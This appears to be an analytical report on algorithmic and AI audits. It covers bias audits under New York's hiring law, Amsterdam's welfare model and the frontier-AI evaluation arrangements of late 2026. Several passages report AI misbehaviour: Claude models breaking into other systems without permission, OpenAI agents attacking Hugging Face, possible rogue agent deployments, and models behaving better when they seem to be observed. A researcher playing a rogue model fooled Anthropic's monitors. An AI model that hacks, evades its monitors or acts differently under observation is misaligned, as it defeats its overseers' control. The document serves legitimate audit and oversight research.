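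DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and the data used. DCWP had a workbook for these reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but its reviewers used neither.

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources for more than complaint-driven enforcement. The first claim is weak because employers can exempt themselves and most test complaints were misdirected. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It refused to investigate why so few people complained, to look for violations beyond complaints,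 or to pursue all the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which performs these bias audits and produced the HireVue audits with overlapping results.

The agency has since become more aggressive. The law firm WilmerHale's alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. His early targets include pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decisions, and the firm advises clients to list their automated hiring tools. It is too early to know whether this will produce better bias audits. A tougher agency can punish an employer for not posting an audit, but the law would still have no pass mark.

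Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers avoided the tools altogether in response to the law, even without enforcement. One company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The law also led employers to publish figures they would otherwise have kept private, and neither study would have been possible without them. But an employer that drops its software may go back to recruiters who are just as biased, and the law does not require anyone to audit recruiters.

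### HireVue and pymetrics

HireVue sells recorded video interviews and software that scores them. In 2019, a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces. HireVue then hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, which carried out an audit in 2020. In January 2021, HireVue announced the result, quoting a conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised" with regard to fairness and bias.

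The audit was much narrower than that sentence suggested. ORCAA examined only one use, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read the report, wrote that it did not support a conclusion about all of HireVue's assessments. The audit did not cover facial analysis or the models HireVue built to predict employees' performance, which critics had objected to most. HireVue made readers accept restrictions before downloading the report, so most people probably knew only the announcement.

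HireVue announced at the same time that it had stopped analysing faces, because its own research had found that this added little to the predictions. No law required the company to commission an audit, and it was reasonable for ORCAA to start with a single use. The problem was HireVue's description of the result, which could easily have led a buyer of one of its custom models to think that the audit covered that model.

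The audit of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with computer games, was also narrow, but readers could see its limits. Christo Wilson and colleagues published it in 2021 as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The researchers from Northeastern University had access to the company's source code and data. They checked whether pymetrics tested each model against the four-fifths rule before releasing it, as it claimed, and whether someone could get around the test by accident or on purpose. They concluded that the company did what it said.

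The researchers did not examine whether the games measure anything useful for a job. This was a large omission, because a tool that chose applicants by lottery would also satisfy the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to the university, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. A sceptic may find these ties too close. But the researchers disclosed the funding, the questions and the terms, much as METR and Redwood later did at OpenAI, so readers can judge how far to trust the result.

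### Clearview AI's perfect score

In early 2020, the facial-recognition company Clearview AI was telling police departments that an independent panel had found its software 100% accurate. The three panel members, including a former chief judge of New York State, had searched for 834 American legislators in Clearview's database and found the right person every time. Clearview said the method followed a well-known test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

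The ACLU strongly disagreed. In its own 2018 test, it had used Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs of other people, and got 28 matches, all of them wrong. Clearview's panel had searched a database built from the internet for people whose pictures are widely available online. The ACLU objected that this did not resemble police work, in which the picture may be a blurred frame from a security camera and the suspect may not be in the database.

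The audit lacked a threat model for ordinary failure. The harm people feared most was a false match that leads to the arrest of an innocent person, which is most likely when the right person is not in the database and the software offers a lookalike. The panel never tested this case. By the 3/*n* rule, 834 searches without an error put the error rate below about 0.4%, but only for clear photographs of well-known people who are in the database.

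In 2021 Clearview submitted its software to a later, more demanding test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ranked it among the more accurate systems. This suggests that the panel had overstated the evidence more than the software's ability. The ranking does not show how police officers use the results, and an accuracy test could not have settled the ACLU's lawsuit against Clearview, which was about privacy.

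### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that this requirement applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor must give one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific remedies and a timetable. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the full list of what an audit report must contain.

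These audits meet several of the conditions that New York's audits do not. The law names the companies and duties it covers, and a further regulation adopted by the European Commission in October 2023 sets rules for the auditors' methods. The auditor must reach a separate conclusion on each duty.

The criteria are the weak point. Some duties are easy to check, such as publishing a platform's terms in the right languages. Others require a platform to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society, or to protect children's safety to a high standard. There is no agreed benchmark for deciding when a recommendation algorithm has met such a duty. Under the 2023 regulation, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses. The auditor may criticise them and still conclude "positive with comments". If two platforms use different standards, the same conclusion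 in their reports can describe different levels of protection.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compared four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024, including EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok. It found that the auditors' methods for assessing three duties concerning algorithms were inconsistent and had little technical depth. The paper recommends that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them, and rely less on the company's documents and explanations. Four reports are a small sample, and differing methods don't prove that either auditor reached the wrong verdict, but they make it hard to compare the verdicts with confidence.

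Defenders of the Act could argue that financial auditing took decades to develop its standards, and that annual reports let auditors learn from one another. The Act also provides for voluntary auditing standards, which could eventually replace each firm's own criteria. This argument is fair for the first few rounds of audits. The reports are public, so outsiders can at least see which criteria each firm used.

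### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set its criteria first, tested a system called Smart Check against them and abandoned it when it failed. Smart Check was a model for deciding which welfare applications the city should investigate. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out age, gender and nationality. The city wanted the model to reduce the number of investigations, increase the share that found a real problem, outperform its caseworkers and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

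The city then had to define bias. The results in the table are for its first model and come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The journalists obtained the model through a public records request.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the flagged that it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
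| Share of everyone that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the gap was 70%, as the last row shows. The measures differ because 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants, which left fewer non-Dutch applicants whom the model could flag wrongly. Earlier investigators had produced such labels for the training data, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If those investigators had been harsher on non-Dutch applicants, the city's chosen measure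 would have understated the model's bias.

The first test used real applications from 2021 and 2022 but did not affect the applicants. When the results showed bias against people with a migration background, the city reweighted the training data until Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags. It then tried the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023.

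The model flagged more people than the old process, was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved a closer look, and was biased in the opposite direction. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag a Dutch applicant than a non-Dutch one. In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot.

A threshold set too low explains part of the failure. More than half the cases in the training data were worth investigating, but the city's caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so a threshold that suited the training data was too low for the people being screened. The city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The city had to run the journalists' tests on its own computers for privacy reasons, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier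 figures.

Amsterdam's critics were not satisfied by the orderly ending. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes several objections:

- A council of welfare recipients and advocates told the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate. The city went ahead.
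- Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought no technical correction could justify judging people by such predictions. He also warned that fixing the average for migrants could leave migrant women worse off.
- The city did not test for bias against parents. The journalists did, and found that the model was more likely to flag them wrongly.
- Elected councillors learned of the project only in the month the city had set for the pilot to begin, after years of work. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

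Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city had decided what to measure, but "equal" is not a workable pass rule, because two groups will almost never have exactly equal results in a sample. If the city had written down how large a difference it would accept, which results would be inconclusive, and what to do if it got them, de Koning would have known in advance whether he could have his extra year.

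Even so, the pilot did what an audit should do, because the city looked for evidence against its own system, found it and acted on it. The welfare recipients objected to the system's purpose, and no result from the pilot could have answered that objection.

### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu popularised the term "audit-washing" in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", means using an inadequate audit to make a system look more trustworthy or lawful than the evidence supports. A company can do this without lying, by quoting a true sentence from a narrow audit and letting readers assume the rest. Critics attribute three harms to the practice, and the evidence for them is uneven.

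False assurance is the best-documented consequence of these audits. HireVue, Clearview and some of the vendors in New York made public claims that went well beyond what their auditors had tested. There is less evidence that anyone believed those claims, such as an employer buying a tool or a police department trusting a match because of the audit. Job applicants in New York were probably not misled often, because even trained students struggled to find the reports. Customers who read the vendors' announcements are more likely to have been misled.

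The claim that audits give companies legal cover rests mostly on argument so far. An employer in New York can meet the audit requirement, and so avoid a fine, with a report that contains almost no information. But that report doesn't protect the employer under federal discrimination law, and a bad result could help someone sue. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may therefore advise an employer to hide the audit and risk the fine, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day. DLA Piper recommends that employers consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which would generally let them withhold the review from an opponent in a lawsuit. The New York evidence thus points more towards companies concealing bad audits than towards companies using good ones for legal protection.

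The third harm is that weak audits may reduce demand for better ones. If random scores and a year of real decisions both satisfy the law, an employer has little reason to pay for an audit of real decisions. This is plausible, and it could happen in the market Gerchick and colleagues found, where 11 auditors worked to very different standards. But nobody has compared what companies pay for, or how thorough their audits are, before and after a weak requirement. The law may even have had the opposite effect on some companies by creating a market for bias audits where there had hardly been one.

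## What laws and company agreements settle before an audit starts

In the autumn of 2026, the leading AI companies promised to let outsiders check their safety work. Six signed an accord with the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to have outside evaluators work inside their offices. California and the European Union already had rules for developers of advanced models, and the EU's AI Act also covers products like the hiring assistant. The table compares what each arrangement settles before an audit starts.

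| Arrangement | Scope | Baseline | Threat model | Verification | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company's frontier models, in training and in use | The company's own controls | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack | An independent outsider, with no stated level of access | None |
| Anthropic's terms with METR | Anthropic's models and safety practices | Anthropic's risk reports, in METR's reviews so far | Catastrophic risks | Access similar to an employee's | A reasoned conclusion rather than a pass mark |
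| OpenAI's pilot | A separate topic for each assessor | Four claims in one assessment, OpenAI's own tests in another | Mainly models that act against their developers | Selected models, records and staff | No numerical limit in the four claims |
| California's frontier AI law | Large developers of the most advanced models | The developer's published framework | Catastrophic risk, as the law defines it | Disclosure of outsiders' role | The developer sets its thresholds |
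| EU code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models | The code and the developer's framework | Four risks, with written scenarios | "Appropriate" access for outsiders | The developer sets what risk is acceptable |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | One system and its intended purpose | The Act's requirements; detailed standards are late | Foreseeable misuse and certain attacks | For hiring software, the vendor checks itself | The vendor sets thresholds before testing |

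Most laws and company agreements settle, at least roughly, which systems and dangers matter. Few include a rule for what counts as passing, and where one exists, the developer writes it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump has adopted for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The executives committed them to four layers of control:

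1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
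4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking followed several incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during tests. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, though the signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

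A safeguard can be "operating as intended" and still not achieve its purpose. Suppose the vendor of the hiring assistant intends its filter to catch the ten most common hidden-text tricks. A filter that catches all ten operates as intended, even if an eleventh trick gets through every time. Accountants who examine a company's controls often ask both whether a control worked as intended and whether it would achieve its purpose if it did. The accord's wording clearly covers only the first question. An auditor can also ask the second if the company agrees.

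### An auditor in December, standards in January

The September accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit.

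The auditor's job has also become less clear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying the companies will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Someone who monitors a system watches for problems and reports them, but may never reach the kind of conclusion an audit requires.

The companies therefore have to hire an auditor a month before the deadline for finishing the standards the auditor will apply. An accountant bound by ISAE 3000 could not accept an assurance engagement with only a timetable for the standards, and would have to wait for them or decline.

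Hiring an auditor early gives the two sides time to agree on a contract, security rules and access. It also lets the auditor point out draft standards that nobody could test. A month's gap may not matter much in work that could take a year.

Starting an audit before the standards are final creates risks. A company may choose a firm that knows computer security and then adopt standards on biological weapons that the firm can't assess. It may agree on a budget for 300 tests and then set a limit that takes 3,000 tests to check. An auditor who helps write the standards may judge its own advice. The contract can easily prevent these problems if it forbids scored tests until the standards are final, lets the auditor reopen the budget, and has someone else draft the standards.

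The missing end date is a bigger weakness than the order, because a company could meet every deadline and still have no audit result in 2028. The board committees will probably hold their January meetings without an audit result, since the auditors will have had at most a month to work and no final standards to apply.

The standards are also internal, so the six companies may be audited against six different sets of standards, much as audit firms applied different standards under the EU's Digital Services Act. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could eventually reduce the differences.

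Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord requires independent assessments but doesn't define who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, defined criteria, disclosure of business ties before the work starts, and independent reviews of the auditors' own work. She discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Her proposals would suit established firms like hers better than small research groups, but she is right about what the accord leaves out.

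Even a well-qualified auditor might have little to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), published four days before the accord, Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in a personal capacity that talk of "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on it.

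If Cotra is right, the companies will find some of their January standards much easier to write than others. An auditor can test the claim "Every internal agent's actions go to a log that the agent cannot alter", but not the claim "Our models are aligned". A company in a hurry could fill its standards with the easier, testable claims.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic committed to "embedded evaluators" in September 2026, shortly before the accord. These are outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk to staff.

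The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, which will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled system for paying them. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture itself while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

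In October Anthropic gave similar access to METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. Evaluators must be independent, so they can't own shares in the company, and they must have expertise, including in how tests can go wrong.

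Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

How much a redaction matters depends on whether readers know about it. METR's approach to risk assessment, published in October, addresses this, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, is an example. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers can then tell whether the redactions removed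 a few details or the main evidence for a conclusion.

In the review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator is more useful if it can publish disagreements like this one. Setting a pass rule in advance doesn't prevent them, because a company and a careful outsider can still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

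Working on site can also make new tests possible. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a rogue model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. That conclusion depends on models continuing to reason in text that people can read, which AISI has since found to be less reliable.

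### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's pledge by promising the same employee-level access, but the pilot that followed covers less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. The table sets out their work, using the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and the assessors' own announcements.

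| Assessor | What it will examine | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people at OpenAI for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Saved copies of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and of OpenAI's monitoring |
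| Transluce, an AI research organisation | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire, which studies how models work internally | What a model's internals reveal about problems in training | Researchers inside OpenAI who use Goodfire's own software |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, so it has more freedom than in July, when it agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. But the assessment would not cover a problem in a smaller run, just as the earlier investigation did not cover the German wiki.

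Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The work could make the models safer, but it would not give outsiders a conclusion to rely on.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unusual review, because it examines the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests rather than the model. A serious gap in the tests would weaken every clean result OpenAI had reported from them. A favourable review would not show that the models are safe, since a model can still fail a good test.

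Apollo's assignment comes closest to setting out claims an auditor can test. Apollo will assess four: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim still needs a pass rule. A single proven attempt would contradict the claim about internal use, but Apollo could support that claim only with complete records of what the models did. Support for the claim about strong tests depends on how many tests Apollo runs. If Apollo runs 3,000 independent tests and finds no subversion, the true rate in similar runs could still be close to 0.1%, or about 1,000 attempts per million. A monitor that catches 99 attempts in 100 would satisfy some readers and alarm others, so Apollo and OpenAI should choose the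 required detection rate before they see the results.

### Redactions and conversations with staff

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its two public reports, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This improves on the terms of the July investigation, which let OpenAI redact almost any non-public information. A company can still have an honest reason to call an embarrassing document confidential, so the rule will be hard to enforce without someone to settle disputes. OpenAI's published protocols include a process for disputes.

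Apollo also can't publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer at the hiring assistant's vendor told the auditor that the hidden-text filter had been off for most of May. Under this rule, the auditor could report this only if the vendor confirmed it or the logs proved it. The rule protects the vendor from an employee who misremembers, and an auditor should look for a second source anyway. But some important facts, such as why a manager ignored a warning, exist only in people's memories. The vendor could keep such a fact out of the report by refusing to confirm it, and readers would learn only that the vendor had refused to confirm something.

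*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a right to "meta-transparency", which lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's reports will also list the questions it could not assess. Meta-transparency is probably the most valuable of Apollo's rights, because access will always have limits and readers need to know what they are.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners. He also concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, and he finds that claim plausible. The pilot can fulfill the accord and still fall short of Altman's promise because the accord's commitments on access are so limited.

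Narrower access may let an assessor with a single question and the records to answer it reach a firmer conclusion than one who can look at everything for a short time. But four narrow assessments can all go well and still miss a problem that none of them covers. An evaluator who is as free as an employee to follow leads is more likely to find it.

### Testers who arrive too late

Outside testers have complained about access for years, though the complaint has changed. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began, tested early versions for dangerous abilities. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* quotes a passage saying that ARC would still need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model. Fine-tuning here means further training to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts might miss.

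By 2026, testers were objecting that they saw only the final version of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that outside tests often took place shortly before a model's public release, when the company might already have been using it internally for months. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo was seeking work as an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but the models and dates in the Hugging Face case support its argument.

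The two complaints are compatible because they concern audits with different scopes. To find out what criminals could do with a released product, an auditor needs the final version, while finding out what could go wrong inside the company also requires earlier versions and the monitoring records. A company that offers only a few days with the finished model has in effect limited the audit to the first question, even if the scope statement promises more.

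METR prefers to assess whole companies at regular intervals rather than one model at each release. For its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down.

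METR says its broad access let it set a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It also warned that sturdier rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July. A regular review can therefore go out of date before the next one.

### Frontier rules in California and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Act addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so it would not cover a biased hiring assistant.

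The Act requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and its safeguards against those risks. When it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Act doesn't require an audit, although an earlier draft did. If outsiders check compliance, they mainly compare the developer's conduct with its own framework, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

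Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice normally have to bring in independent evaluators for their most capable models. They are exempt if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. Outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the word precisely.

Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access, based on access to the model itself, information about it and time for testing. At the lowest level, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers, but they know little else about it. The middle level adds partial access to the model's workings and substantial information about it. At the highest level, evaluators can examine the model's internals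 and have comprehensive information. They argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, and that companies can control much of the security risk.

A shared scale of access levels would help readers, because "level one" is harder to misread than "appropriate". But the right level depends on what the audit is testing. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, deeper access hardly helped an auditor measure a fairness gap but was essential for detecting manipulated answers. If a regulator demanded the highest level for every test, it would create security risks for little benefit, but the lowest level would miss problems that outputs alone can't reveal.

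### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies most hiring software as high-risk. Before selling the hiring assistant in the EU, the vendor will have to complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the product meets the Act's requirements. These requirements cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

For hiring software, the vendor does this assessment itself, without an independent auditor. It reviews its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The Act requires an outside body in fewer cases, such as some biometric systems and some products that already need one under other EU laws. The CE mark on the assistant therefore doesn't show an employer that anyone outside the company has tested it.

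The Act is stricter than the White House accord about some of the conditions. The vendor must state the system's intended purpose, consider foreseeable misuse, and protect the system against attacks such as tampering with the training data. It must also define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. A vendor that tested the assistant and then decided that 97% was good enough would break this rule. But the vendor chooses the threshold, so it could comply with that part of the Act by setting an easy one in advance.

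Detailed standards should make it harder for vendors to defend weak choices. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write "harmonised" standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. Once the EU formally adopts a standard, regulators presume that a vendor who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and without the standards each vendor has to work out for itself what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means.

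Largely because of this delay, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for hiring software, instead of 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU is waiting for its criteria, while the signatories of the White House accord are hiring auditors before theirs are settled. Waiting should make the assessments more consistent, if the standards are ready in time. It also gives vendors 16 more months to sell hiring software without a conformity assessment, and until then applicants have to rely on older discrimination and privacy laws.

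## Whether the conditions must always come first

The case for settling the conditions before an audit starts rests on three premises:

1. A test score supports a conclusion only if the conclusion names a system, a standard and the sources of harm considered.
2. If someone chooses these after seeing the results, or the auditee chooses them alone, a good score was likely whether or not the system is sound.
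3. Evidence counts only if it comes from the system that the conclusion names.

An audit without these conditions therefore cannot justify a finding that the system is sound. Each premise is slightly too strong as stated, but weaker versions are enough to support the argument's conclusion.

### Testing the premises

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) points out that an audit can be useful without a standard to pass. If an accountant finds that a firm's debts exceed its assets, the firm may be insolvent, but it has not failed the audit. Similarly, an AI auditor could establish whether a company trained its model on copyrighted books and leave lawmakers to decide whether that is acceptable. But the accountant still needs rules for what counts as a debt, and listing debts and assets is not the same as judging the firm sound. An auditor who wants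 to judge the hiring assistant sound has to specify which uses and harms the verdict covers and which standard it is based on, or readers will have to guess.

Amsterdam chose the criteria for its own welfare model, and the model failed them. This is a counterexample to the claim about who chooses the criteria. A pass would also have been informative, because the criteria were hard to meet. The value of an audit result depends on how likely an unsound system was to pass.

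Suppose an employer thinks the hiring assistant is as likely to be sound as unsound, and a sound one would pass the test 95% of the time. If an unsound one would pass with probability *u*, then after a pass the employer should believe the assistant is sound with probability

0.95 / (0.95 + *u*)

If a strict rule is fixed in advance, *u*, the chance that a faulty assistant passes, might be 0.05, and a pass raises the employer's confidence in the assistant from 50% to 95%. If the vendor tried many measures and reported the best, *u* might be 0.90, and a pass raises that confidence from 50% to only 51%. An honest vendor may have chosen a strict test without being required to, but the employer can't know that without some way to estimate *u*, such as seeing the test run on an assistant with a known fault.

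The demand for evidence from the named system is too strict if taken literally. Engineers crash-test cars that nobody will ever drive, and buyers of the same model rightly trust the results because the factory builds the cars alike. Evidence about one AI system can likewise count for another if there is good reason to think the two behave alike.

That reason is often missing for AI, even when the model is identical. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research organisation Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. An auditor who signs in under a recognisable name may therefore see better behaviour than a customer would.

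With these changes, the argument still rules out a clean verdict when the conditions are missing, but it allows testing a system before they exist.

### Evidence before standards

Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead the investigation of OpenAI's agents, thinks the conditions for an audit can't exist yet for one large danger. In September 2026, several AI leaders were calling for slower development, and Anthropic's chief executive proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to make any slowdown verifiable. Cotra thinks this role is worth aiming for but worries that people are "putting the cart before the horse".

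Her subject is loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape or override human direction. She argues that before people can discuss standards for it, they need a shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well those efforts work. No company publishes claims that cover all the important questions. Even a forecast for the next few months is hard to defend, because AI systems might suddenly speed up their own development.

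Cotra therefore wants outsiders to produce evidence rather than verify claims. Investigators would form hypotheses about the risk and look for varied ways to test them, as scientists do. They would publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, for three reasons:

- Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, which are usually too vague to copy.
- Scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards. They could be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain much less than company employees from moving fast.
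- Readers could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

She admits that confidentiality and lack of time will limit this. The report on OpenAI's agents explained its methods in an appendix but did not include the investigators' prompts or code. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* makes a related argument. It warns that publishing only safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) would distort what people believe, and recommends reports that compile the evidence about the risk.

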